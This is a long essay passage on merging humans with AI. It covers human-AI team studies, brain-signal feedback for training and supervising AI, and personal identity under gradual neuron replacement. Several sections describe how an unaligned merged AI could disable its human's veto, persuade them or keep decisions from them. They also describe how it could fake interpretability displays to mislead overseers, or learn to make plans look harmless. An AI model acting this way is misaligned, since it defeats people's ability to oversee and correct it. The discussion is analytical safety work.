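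Speed determines whether people keep control of AI only if the rules allow faster systems to operate without them. A law that requires a doctor's signature on every prescription applies to all clinics, so no clinic can gain an advantage by leaving out the doctor. Similar laws could keep people involved in important AI decisions without any merging. A faster link between brains and computers would then make these laws easier to follow, which is a more realistic benefit than making people faster than machines.

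### Whether people still improve the results

A slow human partner may be worth waiting for if they improve the results, and chess once gave people reason to hope they would. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers mattered more than the strength of the player or the machine.

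Teams of a human and a chess program, known as centaurs, didn't keep their advantage over programs playing alone. Chess programs now play so far above any human that someone who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can use programs and have days to think, nearly all games end in draws. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and people may remain useful for longer in work where somebody has to decide what counts as success.

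Experiments on other tasks have produced a similar pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

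When people were better than the AI system, adding AI improved on people alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, adding people made results worse than AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds, people got 81 per cent right, AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. A likely explanation is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI system.

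Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, looked more promising than tasks that involved making a decision. The average effect for creation tasks was positive (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 of the 370 comparisons and did not differ reliably from zero.

The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's, and some newer studies leave out the most important comparison here, which is with AI working alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with the solutions of people who worked alone without AI, those of pairs without AI were 0.24 standard deviations better, those of individuals with AI were 0.37 better, and those of pairs with AI were 0.39 better. An AI system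 was at least as useful as a colleague. But no group consisted of AI alone, so the experiment can't show how much the people contributed.

Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors, and the language model GPT-4 alone, on diagnosing patients from written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for doctors with only ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could use GPT-4 had access to better reasoning than their own but made little use of it.

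*Human–AI collaboration*, published in February 2026, tested several AI partners in a computer game and found that players preferred partners that took account of the players' actions over those that only maximized the score. This finding is useful for designing AI systems that are pleasant to work with, but people can feel that they are contributing without being in control.

Advocates could argue that a closer link would help people judge when to trust AI. *Alignment as Neural Integration* makes a similar proposal. It compares AI to a new layer of the brain and points out that the anterior cingulate cortex, which detects conflicts, does more than pass messages along. A chat window only transmits text, so a reader can miss a fluently worded mistake. The essay calls for a mechanism that keeps a lasting record of the person's values and checks the AI system's outputs against it. That might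 help, but ordinary software could hold the record, and the mechanism would itself have to be aligned.

It is also possible to test whether a brain signal improves a joint decision. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning* deals with robots that work alongside people and can use electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. As *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) explains, adding EEG can improve a robot's predictions on average and still make particular ones worse. The paper therefore measures a gain for each decision i,

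Gᵢ = L(prediction without EEG) − L(prediction with EEG)

where L is the size of the prediction's error, so a positive gain means that the EEG helped. A further measure tests whether the gain depends on the recording that belongs to that decision. If recordings from other moments help just as much, the person's reaction to this decision has added nothing. Studies of merging would need a similar test to distinguish a person who contributes from one who is merely connected.

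### Whether joined minds would share their goals

The case for merging also depends on the claim that an AI system would adopt a person's goals if it became part of them. Strad, a newcomer to AI safety who finds the idea comforting, writes that the system's motives would be "intrinsically tied to ours", and seems to think this tie would be stronger than one created by programming.

But physically connecting an AI system to a person's brain wouldn't give the system that person's goals. A tumour is part of its host, shares nearly all its host's genes and depends on its host's blood supply, yet its growth harms the host. If an AI system needed a living brain to run, that would give it a reason to keep the brain alive but not to obey the person.

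niplav argues that an unaligned AI system would have a reason to get rid of its human part. Suppose that the system could achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody interfered, but that the person would block it completely 30 per cent of the time. It could then expect to achieve 70 units, so disabling the person's veto would be worthwhile at any cost below 30. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that the person doesn't share. The system wouldn't have to kill the person. It could persuade them to stop objecting, or arrange the work so that the important decisions never reached them.

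*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) offers a good reply. It showed mathematically that an AI system that is unsure what people want can have a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's choice is evidence of what it should do. A merged system that worked this way would treat an objection as evidence instead of an obstacle. However, the reason disappears once the system is certain what the person wants, which is harmless if the system is right but dangerous if it is wrong. A constant supply of brain data might make it certain sooner. Engineers would also have to build in this uncertainty before they connected anyone, and it would work just as well in a system without a brain link.

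Write access to the brain would give an unaligned system new ways to overcome a person's resistance. Engineers could limit the system to a few bits per second and a few brain regions, but niplav doubts that this would be enough, because brain regions aren't isolated from one another. The limits would also make the link less useful. A device that only reads the brain would prevent direct control but not manipulation. In niplav's example, a person inspects an AI system's inner workings with software that displays them as pictures. A system that understood both the software and human psychology could change its workings so that the pictures misled the person, perhaps by suggesting that it was suffering and should be freed.

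No experiment has tested how easily an AI system could take over a person through an implant. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the MIT Media Lab, calls direct research on the risks to human agency infeasible for now, partly because neural interfaces are at an early stage. The argument about write access therefore rests on reasoning about incentives and brains, and the probability of a takeover is hard to estimate. The possible harm is severe enough that advocates should have to show a device is safe before anyone uses it to give an AI write access to a person's brain.

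Carl Shulman, who has long researched risks from AI, thinks merging can't solve the problem because it requires already having a solution. In a comment quoted under niplav's essay, he says people would need an aligned AI system to link with. Once they had one, they wouldn't need to merge to be safe, and the system could help them merge later if they still wanted to.

Advocates can answer that alignment comes in degrees. People could first connect themselves to fairly harmless AI systems and develop alongside them, so that they never had to join a finished superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an artificial extension that has the same basic architecture as the brain and gradually grows together with it. They think someone with such an extension might remain roughly human-like and keep their original values. This is the most plausible way for merging to preserve a person's goals,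 but current AI systems are not extensions of this kind, and connecting a brain to a very different program could change the person's values.

Gradual merging is also risky because a weak system's good behaviour is limited evidence of how a stronger successor will behave once it no longer depends on the person. By then, the person may be unable to manage without the system.

Pugnet's contrast between control and integration leaves out much of what alignment researchers do. When developers train an AI system on people's judgments, they try to change what it pursues instead of only restricting what it can do, and this doesn't require a brain link. An integrated system would still need outside control, because someone would have to test the connection and be able to cut it.

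### Using brain data to train and supervise AI

The alignment aid mentioned earlier is a more modest proposal. It leaves people and AI systems separate and only reads the brain. Scalp electrodes might be enough.

Developers already use human judgments to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a program called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit of information. A brain recording might also show how strongly the person reacted, and whether an answer seemed wrong, offensive or funny. It is unclear whether brain recordings would be much better than asking people for several ratings from 1 to 10.

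Some researchers hope that brain signals can help align AI with what people want. Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, called his field "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem" in Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*. He co-founded a company that develops the technology. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large AI models directly on brain data, including activity in regions that respond to how much a person values something. Some of this activity is automatic, so it might show what people want without their having to report it.

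Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, tested a simple version of the idea on simulated cars. They analysed EEG recordings from 20 people who drove in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. When the drivers had to react, their brains produced a strong P3, the kind of response that P300 spellers detect. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from the view of the road whether it would provoke a strong response, and the network was right 82 per cent of the time. They then trained a driving program with the reward

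r = −(predicted brain response) − 100 if it crashes − 1 if it stands still + a term for keeping a good distance

The program thus learned to avoid situations that would demand sudden effort from a human driver, and nobody had to wear electrodes during training.

In the braking test, the program averaged a driving score of 79 out of 100. A program trained with ordinary human feedback averaged 66, and one trained with neither kind of feedback averaged 16. In a test of left turns, the averages were 57, 49 and 45, in the same order. But each average came from only five training runs, and in the braking test the two best methods had spreads of 31 and 39 points. If these are standard deviations, the 13-point lead has a standard error of about 22 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The ordinary feedback also came from only three people.

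The P3 is also a narrow signal. The program learned from it roughly that a car braking suddenly ahead is bad, which a programmer could have specified directly. The signal carried no information about how a driver would weigh a passenger's comfort against a pedestrian's safety.

In work published in August 2026, a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, and Microsoft Research Asia tried to get more detail from the brain by recording EEG while people watched an AI system perform tasks. They found one pattern when the system pursued the wrong goal and another when it pursued the right goal by an unexpected method. For example, a robot helping a thirsty person has mistaken the goal if it hands the cup to somebody else, but has only chosen another method if it fetches a bottle instead. Distinguishing these reactions would show whether the system should reconsider the goal or just the plan. In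 simulations, a system that used both signals adapted fastest when a person's goal suddenly changed. KAIST's announcement gives no accuracy figure for the decoding, so it is hard to tell how well the method would work with real brain signals.

Other researchers have looked for signals of value itself. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* drew on neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, an area that represents how much an option is worth. In a hypothetical version of the original task, software had to learn a sequence of actions that would get a monkey the reward it had chosen. Measuring these neurons directly requires electrodes in the brain. *From surface to depth* instead used EEG to estimate activity in the ventral striatum, a reward area deep in the brain. The estimates were good enough to make the method look feasible,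 but applying a model to people it had not been trained on remained difficult.

The clearest use of brain signals so far has been to detect a robot's mistakes. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used these signals to speed up a robot arm's learning. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of people working with robots and found average detection accuracies from 54 to 87.2 per cent. In most of the studies, the researchers staged the mistakes.

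Staged mistakes can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 80 per cent of mistakes and 80 per cent of correct actions, and a robot performs 1,000 actions. If a quarter of them are mistakes, the detector catches 200 and raises 150 false alarms, so 57 per cent of its alarms are genuine. If only one action in 100 is a mistake, it catches 8 and raises 198 false alarms, so fewer than 4 per cent are genuine. A detector like this would be a poor guide to the rare, serious mistakes that supervisors of advanced AI would mostly be looking for.

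A shortage of brain recordings may be easier to overcome than these problems. Interaxon, which makes a sleep-tracking headband, trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of its users' brain recordings, though its privacy policy had not explicitly mentioned this use, according to Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor*.

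More brain data will help only if researchers interpret them correctly. A smoker's brain may respond strongly to a cigarette even though the smoker wants to quit, and a system that learned the smoker's values from that response would buy them cigarettes. niplav doubts that the brain stores a clear record of what a person ultimately wants, separate from what they want as a means to something else.

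Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how such misinterpretations affect AI systems that infer goals from behaviour. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of how people behave can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goal. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Nobody has shown that the same is true of brain signals, but if it is, better neuroscience would steadily make the inferred goals more accurate.

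niplav expects interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI systems, to do more for safety than work on BCIs. Collecting the arguments on both sides nevertheless raised niplav's tentative estimate of the value of BCI research by about half. Brain data could make AI systems easier to correct in everyday tasks, where people know a mistake when they see one. With a system far more capable than its supervisors, a brain signal can show only whether a plan seems wrong to them. If they can't see what is wrong with it, their brains will produce no error signal to record, and a system trained to avoid such signals might learn to make its plans look harmless.

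## Whether the merged being would still be the same conscious person

A person whose brain slowed down a much faster AI system could reduce the delay by letting artificial parts take over the brain's work. Chalmers writes in *Mind Uploading* (2014, first published in 2010 as part of a longer paper) that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". If he is right, a merge that starts with an implant in a healthy brain could end, like uploading, with no biological brain left, and anyone who began it would have reason to ask whether they would survive.

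Chalmers asks separately whether the resulting being would be conscious, meaning that it would feel like something to be that being, and whether it would be the same person who began the merger. The answers can differ. A molecule-for-molecule twin of a woman would be as conscious as she is, but if she were killed, she would be dead even if the twin lived on.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

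Chalmers first set out the best-known argument that consciousness would survive gradual replacement in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. In his later version, tiny robots enter the brain. Each attaches itself to one neuron, learns how that neuron responds to its inputs, and then takes its place. The argument runs:

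1. Each artificial part does exactly what the old neuron did, so it affects its neighbours in the same way.
2. The person therefore behaves just as they would have without the robots, and still says that they are conscious.
3. By the time the last neuron has gone, the person's consciousness has either vanished suddenly, faded gradually or persisted.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly.
5. It is also unlikely to fade while the person notices nothing.
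6. So it persists, and the fully artificial brain is conscious.

Chalmers defends premise 4 by dividing the replacement into smaller steps. Suppose that consciousness vanished when the robots replaced one piece of brain. The robots could instead have replaced that piece in ten stages. Consciousness would then either fade over the ten stages or vanish at one of them, and the robots could divide that stage further. If consciousness still vanished suddenly however finely they divided the stages, all of a person's consciousness would depend on a single neuron or something even smaller.

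For premise 5, Chalmers imagines Joe, a man whose brain is half silicon, at a basketball game. Mogensen (2025) retells the example in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. The players wear glaring red and yellow, but Joe experiences the colours as tepid pink and murky brown, and the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. He still reports bright colours and a deafening noise, because his brain works just as it did before. In one sense of "believe", he believes what he says. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that a rational person whose brain works normally could be so wrong about his own experience.

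### The biological reply

Chalmers thinks that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system interact, not on what they are made of. A simulated computer really computes because computing depends on the same thing, whereas a simulated rainstorm leaves everything dry. The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the rainstorm to argue the opposite. He writes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were a kind of computation, and he suspects that it depends on being alive. Both agree that simulated rain makes nothing wet, so the example can't settle whether consciousness is like computing or like wetness.

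Seth says that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle", because no silicon part could do exactly what a neuron does. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) gives two examples. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, and silicon parts would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism. A chip has no such metabolism, so engineers would have to imitate one to make the chip fire at the right times.

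Chalmers sets a lower standard in *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, where an artificial brain only has to match the original to within something like its ordinary background noise. He treats simulating more of a neuron's chemistry as extra work but not an obstacle in principle. This is a reasonable answer about uploading in general, but it weakens the argument about Joe. Small mismatches in billions of parts could add up, and Joe might notice his experience fading and say so, in which case the fading would not be strange. The argument is most convincing for perfect parts, which nobody knows how to make.

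Seth's objection also doesn't refute the principle because, as Mogensen points out, Chalmers claims only that a perfect duplicate would be conscious if one could exist. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, accordingly distinguishes two biological views: that ordinary computers will never do everything a conscious brain does, and that they might do it all but still feel nothing.

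Anyone who thinks a duplicate might feel nothing has to explain what happens to Joe. The philosopher Ned Block replies that Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove. If consciousness depends on living tissue, Joe's experience does change, but he may not experience the change. Block also argues that something is wrong with Joe, because his ability to observe his own experience is failing badly. Calling him healthy because his parts interact normally assumes that only their interactions matter.

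Mogensen describes how Joe could lose consciousness without ever seeing faded colours. Water is essentially H₂O, so another clear, drinkable liquid would not be water. Similarly, the experience of watching the game might essentially be a pattern of activity across a brain. As silicon replaces tissue, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is running through a brain. So it becomes less and less true that Joe is having the experience, until it is plainly false. On this view, consciousness never switches off at a particular neuron, and Joe is never determinately wrong about how bright the uniforms look. But for part of the process there is no definite answer to whether Joe experiences anything at all, which many people find hard to make sense of. Mogensen calls his assumptions plausible but controversial, and uses them to resist Chalmers's argument without trying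 to prove that silicon brains lack consciousness.

Trying the procedure on a volunteer would not settle the dispute. Schneider has proposed replacing someone's neurons with chips a few at a time and checking for lost experience. But if the chips worked perfectly, the volunteer would report that nothing had changed whichever theory was true. Chalmers expects that most people would still be convinced that consciousness survives the change once their friends and relatives had partly artificial brains and behaved normally. He is probably right about what people would believe, but machines that only seemed conscious could convince them too.

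Experts disagree about whether machines can be conscious. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers that Schwitzgebel cites in *AI and Consciousness*, 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 60 per cent by 2100. Seth acknowledges that his view is a minority one and that he has no decisive argument for it.

Even if Chalmers is right, his argument applies much better to a half-replaced brain than to Musk's tertiary layer. An AI module that gives someone a new ability does not duplicate anything, and it changes how the rest of the brain behaves. The replacement argument does not address whether the module would be conscious, or whether it would share in the person's consciousness.

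### What makes someone the same person

On biological theories of personal identity, a person survives as long as their brain or living body does. Psychological theories require continuity of memory, intention and character, with earlier mental states causing later ones. On a further-fact view, whether someone is the same person is an additional fact, not settled by facts about their body and their mental states at each moment.

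Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological theory of personal identity, 17 per cent a biological one and 12 per cent a further-fact view. Respondents also considered a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact copy out of new matter. Overall, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent leaned towards death. Supporters of psychological theories chose survival by 67 per cent to 22, and supporters of biological theories chose death by 70 per cent to 12. In the 2020 edition, respondents considered uploading, and more chose death than survival.

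The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity may not be what people should care about. Suppose surgeons moved the two halves of a woman's brain into two new bodies, and both halves worked well. Two people would wake up with her memories. They can't both be her, since they are different people, and nothing favours one over the other. But if only one half had woken up, she would have survived, and it seems wrong to say she died because the other half woke up too. Parfit concluded that what matters is a psychological connection to somebody in the future, and a person can have that connection to two people at once.

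The four views give different verdicts on three ways of merging.

| View | AI module added to a whole brain | Half the brain replaced | Whole brain replaced, then copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The person survives, because the brain does | Depends on whether the remaining half is enough | The person died before the copying |
| Psychological | The person survives, unless the module changes memory or character too abruptly | The person survives if the new parts carry on the old mental life | Either machine alone would qualify, but two machines can't be one person |
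| Further fact | Probably survives, but continuity doesn't prove it | Perhaps survives; no test could tell | At most one machine is the person; no test could tell which |
| Parfit's | What matters continues | What matters continues, even if "the same person?" has no clear answer | What matters continues in both machines |

On some biological theories of personal identity, a person could survive having half their brain replaced with silicon. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and nobody thinks that the child has died. If a person can survive with only half a working brain, they should also survive when silicon replaces the other half. They would not survive on a stricter theory, which holds that a person is the material they are made of.

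Copying causes the most trouble for psychological theories of personal identity. One possible fix is that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, such as the machine that was already running before anyone copied it. But then a person's survival could depend on events that never physically affect them. For example, if the original machine broke down just before the copy started, the copy would become the person, but otherwise it would be somebody else.

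### Whether slow replacement is safer

Chalmers thinks that a person would probably survive complete replacement if it happened gradually. Suppose that engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month, and call him Daveₙ after n months. If no single month's work ends his life, then

Dave₀ = Dave₁ = Dave₂ = … = Dave₁₀₀

and the man with the wholly artificial brain is Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say which month killed him. Smaller steps would make this harder still, until a critic had to say that losing one neuron can be fatal, although neurons die in everyone.

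Arguments of this form can mislead. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing every grain does. Survival might likewise come in degrees, so that Dave slowly ceases to exist without a moment of death. Chalmers answers that, if so, the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain would also be slowly killing everyone. But that turnover replaces living matter with living matter, so a biological theorist can say that it keeps the same organ going, whereas the engineers are gradually removing the organ.

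Scanning a brain to upload it looks more dangerous than replacing it slowly. If a scanner left Dave's brain unharmed and a computer ran the copy, most people would say that the man in the scanner was still Dave and the program was somebody new. Destroying his brain would not seem to turn the program into Dave. Chalmers finds this argument forceful and would hesitate to let anyone destroy his own brain to upload him, although his instincts favour optimism. He is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind.

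Keith Wiley and Randal Koene deny that the speed at which neurons are replaced affects whether a person survives. Weber sets out their argument in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* to answer it. Replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days. We can imagine going faster and faster until all the neurons are replaced at once, and there seems to be no particular speed above which the person would die. Replacing everything at once hardly differs from building a new brain from a scan. Wiley and Koene conclude that a person survives either both slow replacement and copying, or neither.

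Weber replies that this argument proves too much, because it would apply to trees and cars as well. A car can survive having its parts replaced over the years, but if a mechanic discarded them all and built the same model from new ones, the owner would have a new car. In Weber's view, the speed of replacement matters only as a sign of what philosophers call immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states bring about its own later states. During slow replacement, most of the brain is always in place to help produce its next state. When everything is replaced at once, very little of this causation links the old brain to the new one.

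This is a reason to prefer slow replacement, but it doesn't fully answer Wiley and Koene. Immanent causation also comes in degrees, so they can ask how much of it a person needs. Supporters of a strict biological theory would say that even the slowest replacement ends in death.

### Schneider's case against merging

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in her book *Artificial You* (2019) that people who merge with AI may end their lives without knowing it. If silicon can't be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave a being that behaved like the person but felt nothing. Even if silicon can be conscious, too many changes might produce a different person. The Next Web (2019) reported that she used the phrase "suicide for the human mind" in a newspaper article about Neuralink.

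She argues mainly against patternism, the view that a person is the pattern of information processing in their brain. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The molecules change constantly, but the pattern lasts. Many advocates of merging find patternism attractive because a computer could, in principle, run the same pattern.

Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract from the book, tests the view on Jake Sullivan, the hero of a novel by Robert Sawyer. Jake has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. He lies down in the scanner expecting to wake up healthy. When the scan is over, he is still there with his tumour, while the android starts a new life as Jake. Both have Jake's pattern, but only one can be Jake, so having the pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake.

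Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. The man with the tumour meets it and the android doesn't. But this saves patternism only by giving up the claim that people can survive by uploading, which was much of the theory's appeal.

Merging need not involve a copy, so the objection to copying, though a good one, does not apply to every merger. Schneider and Joseph Corabi had argued elsewhere that even gradual uploading breaks the continuous path when a computer assembles the data. Chalmers thinks they misunderstood the procedure. The brain goes from wholly biological to 99 per cent biological, then 98, and no new system ever starts up somewhere else. He also doubts that objects need continuous paths, since a university can move to another town by decree without passing through the places in between.

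Her remaining warning is about too many changes, but ordinary life also changes people a great deal, and few would say that an eight-year-old has died by the time she is 40. Chalmers applies the same thought to enhancement. He thinks the original person survives if engineers overhaul their mind one component at a time and each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before.

The comparison with growing up is reassuring for small improvements, but less so for the changes that would let people keep pace with AI. Under a psychological theory of identity, someone remains the same person only if an enhancement preserves their overall mental make-up, which radical enhancement is meant to change. Gradual change helps preserve identity, provided that the person's memories and aims shape each new stage. Years of gradual updates from a company's server might keep each stage similar to the last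 but leave little that came from the person.

Schneider shows that whether a person would survive merging with AI depends on disputed theories, and that someone who chooses wrongly may die, though she does not show that merging would kill anyone. The risk to identity seems small for a modest implant that improves memory, since people survive strokes that change them much more. The risk grows as more tissue is replaced and becomes serious once nobody could restore the original.

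### When the brain does one per cent of the thinking

Merging might not remove any brain tissue. Suppose a woman keeps her whole brain and adds AI modules until they do 99 times as much thinking as her brain. Her biological part then does 1 per cent of the thinking, as Dave's did after 99 months. But Dave's artificial parts do what his own neurons used to do, so they carry on his memories and habits. Her modules do new work, and her brain has lost nothing. Its share of the thinking has shrunk only because the total has grown, like the share of work done by a founder who still works full time at a company that has grown to a hundred people.

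On a biological theory, she has survived completely, and the same is true on a psychological theory as long as her brain still holds her memories and character. If the extended-mind argument is right, the modules may also count as part of her mind, but this would enlarge her mind without endangering her life. We can therefore infer almost nothing about her survival from the percentage alone. Moving her memories into the modules and forgetting them herself would matter more, because her brain would then hold less of what a psychological theory counts as her.

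The case is harder when her brain dies. The system loses 1 per cent of its capacity, and her colleagues may hardly notice. If the modules only analysed data for her, the remaining system is an AI that used to work with a woman who is now dead. If they had taken over her memories, plans and ways of responding, then on a psychological theory of identity, the system might still be her.

Schneider's newspaper article used a story by Greg Egan to make this point, according to *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be "Suicide for the mind"*. In the story, doctors give every newborn a device called the jewel, which learns to imitate the person's thoughts and behaviour. Schneider asks whether the person is the brain or the jewel, and doubts that it could ever be the jewel. While both are running, the jewel seems to be a duplicate of the person in the same skull.

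A remark by Chalmers about backup copies suggests that whether a person survives in a device may depend on whether the device and the brain affect each other. A copy that only records what the brain does is not part of the same system, so the brain's death would leave only a good imitation. But if the brain and the device constantly shape each other's activity, it is more natural to treat them as one system that loses a part when the brain dies. Real implants could fall anywhere between these two cases, and their makers would have a commercial reason to describe an imitation as survival.

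Some enthusiasts for merging suggest testing the implant by sedating the brain with an anaesthetic that leaves the implant running. If the implant then reports that it feels like the same person and that little has changed, they conclude that most of the person's consciousness has already moved into it. The test could show that the implant can work without the brain, but not that the implant is conscious, because a device trained on someone's speech would give the same report whether or not it was conscious. It also could not show that a conscious implant was the same person, since Jake's android would pass too.

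### Survival of the person and survival of their values

Merging can help someone live longer only if that person survives it. For merging to keep humans in control of AI, as some argue it would, human values must continue to guide what powerful systems do. Either can happen without the other. If an implant gradually made a person stop caring about everything they once valued, that person would still be alive. Someone who leaves money to a charity can have their values carried out long after their death, and an AI system could do the same for them without being connected to their brain.

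Which of these a person should want depends partly on whether survival matters as much as it seems to. Chalmers leans towards the view that there is no deep fact about whether a person survives, and that special concern for one's own future may therefore have no rational basis, but he says he finds this concern impossible to give up. Even if he is right, a person can reasonably want their projects to succeed.

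In the 1 per cent case, the woman's values could have more or less influence than her share of the thinking suggests. If her brain chooses the goals and the modules work out how to reach them, her 1 per cent of the thinking directs the rest. If the modules choose the goals, she is alive and unharmed, but the system she is part of may be pursuing something she would reject.

In *Mind design*, Schneider warns that if AI systems can't be conscious, replacing biological minds with them would leave a world with no experience in it. After the woman's death, her modules might go on promoting the music and friendships she valued, but if Seth is right about silicon, they would never enjoy any of it.

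## Whether integration would be good for people and societies

Someone could survive a merge with their values intact and still be worse off than before. Chalmers thinks that merging would nevertheless be the most attractive future for people in a world with superintelligent machines. He reaches this conclusion by eliminating the alternatives:

1. Once superintelligent machines exist, people face extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration.
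2. Extinction is clearly undesirable.
3. Isolation, in which people have little or no contact with the machines, would be like living in a country that shuts out progress made elsewhere.
4. Inferiority, in which people share a world with machines that far surpass them, may not work, because the machines would operate so much faster. It would also threaten to make human lives much less significant.
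5. So integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, is the best option.

Chalmers grants that being inferior to the machines might be more appealing if they valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer.

### Whether there are only four options

Premise 1 assumes that the machines already exist. People could instead decide not to build them, or wait until they understand them better.

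"Inferiority" also covers two very different situations. A finance minister usually knows less economics than the ministry's staff but still decides the budget, and people might likewise keep authority over machines far more capable than themselves. It is uncertain whether such control could last, but it should be considered as a possible outcome, and it would be much less humiliating than living as a pet.

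People do not all have to choose the same option. Some might merge while others lived apart, as the Amish live apart from much of American technology. This would work only as long as the more powerful neighbours of those living apart left them alone.

The argument also compares the options as if each were sure to succeed. A person could agree with Chalmers about which future is best and still sensibly aim for another that is more likely to go well. Suppose someone values a successful merge at 100, life under benevolent machines at 70 and a disaster at 0. If life under the machines has a 90 per cent chance of going well, it is worth 63 on average, so merging is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 63 per cent.

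### Life under a benevolent AI

Much of what people value doesn't depend on being the most capable beings. People still play chess even though a phone can beat them, and parents don't lose interest in their children when they learn that someone else could raise them better. Many religious believers think an infinitely greater mind exists, and few conclude from this that their own lives are insignificant.

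Some work would lose its point, however. If an AI system could cure a disease in an afternoon, a researcher who had spent ten years trying to cure it could continue her work only as a hobby. Merging with AI might not restore her role. If her AI modules found the cure while her brain did 1 per cent of the thinking, she might feel that she had only watched the discovery.

A deeper worry is that an AI could have unchecked power over people. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody can interfere with them at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master may change his mind. By this standard, people under a benevolent AI would be unfree however pleasantly they lived. This is a strong reason to reject some forms of inferiority to AI, but the objection is to the AI's power rather than its intelligence. A merged person whose AI half ran on a company's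 servers could be unfree for the same reason.

### New abilities and old values

Chalmers's argument shows at most that merging is better than the alternatives. Bostrom has tried to show that going beyond human limits would be good in itself. His essay "Transhumanist Values" compares people with chimpanzees, which can't understand what it is like to be human, and suggests that people may be just as unable to imagine the best lives open to minds with greater abilities. A later essay, "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", defines a posthuman as a being whose health, thinking or emotional life goes far beyond what any present-day human could reach without new technology.

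Bostrom does not think this would require people to abandon their present values. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is valuable to you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it. Someone who has never learned to follow a fugue may already have values that fugues would satisfy. In the same way, a posthuman life might fulfil a person's existing values in ways they can't yet picture. Strad claims more modestly that merging might carry human values further into the future than building a separate superintelligence would, but wonders whether a society of merged beings would still feel human.

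Lewis's test works only if becoming acquainted with something leaves a person's judgment sound. A device that writes to the brain could change the judgment itself. If an implant made its users love having it, their approval would not be evidence that it was good for them. The change could also be accidental. An implant might raise someone's income by improving their concentration while slightly dulling their empathy, and they might never miss the empathy they had lost. Asking users again with the device switched off would help, but people deeply integrated with an AI system could not easily switch it off.

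### Agar and Sandel on human nature

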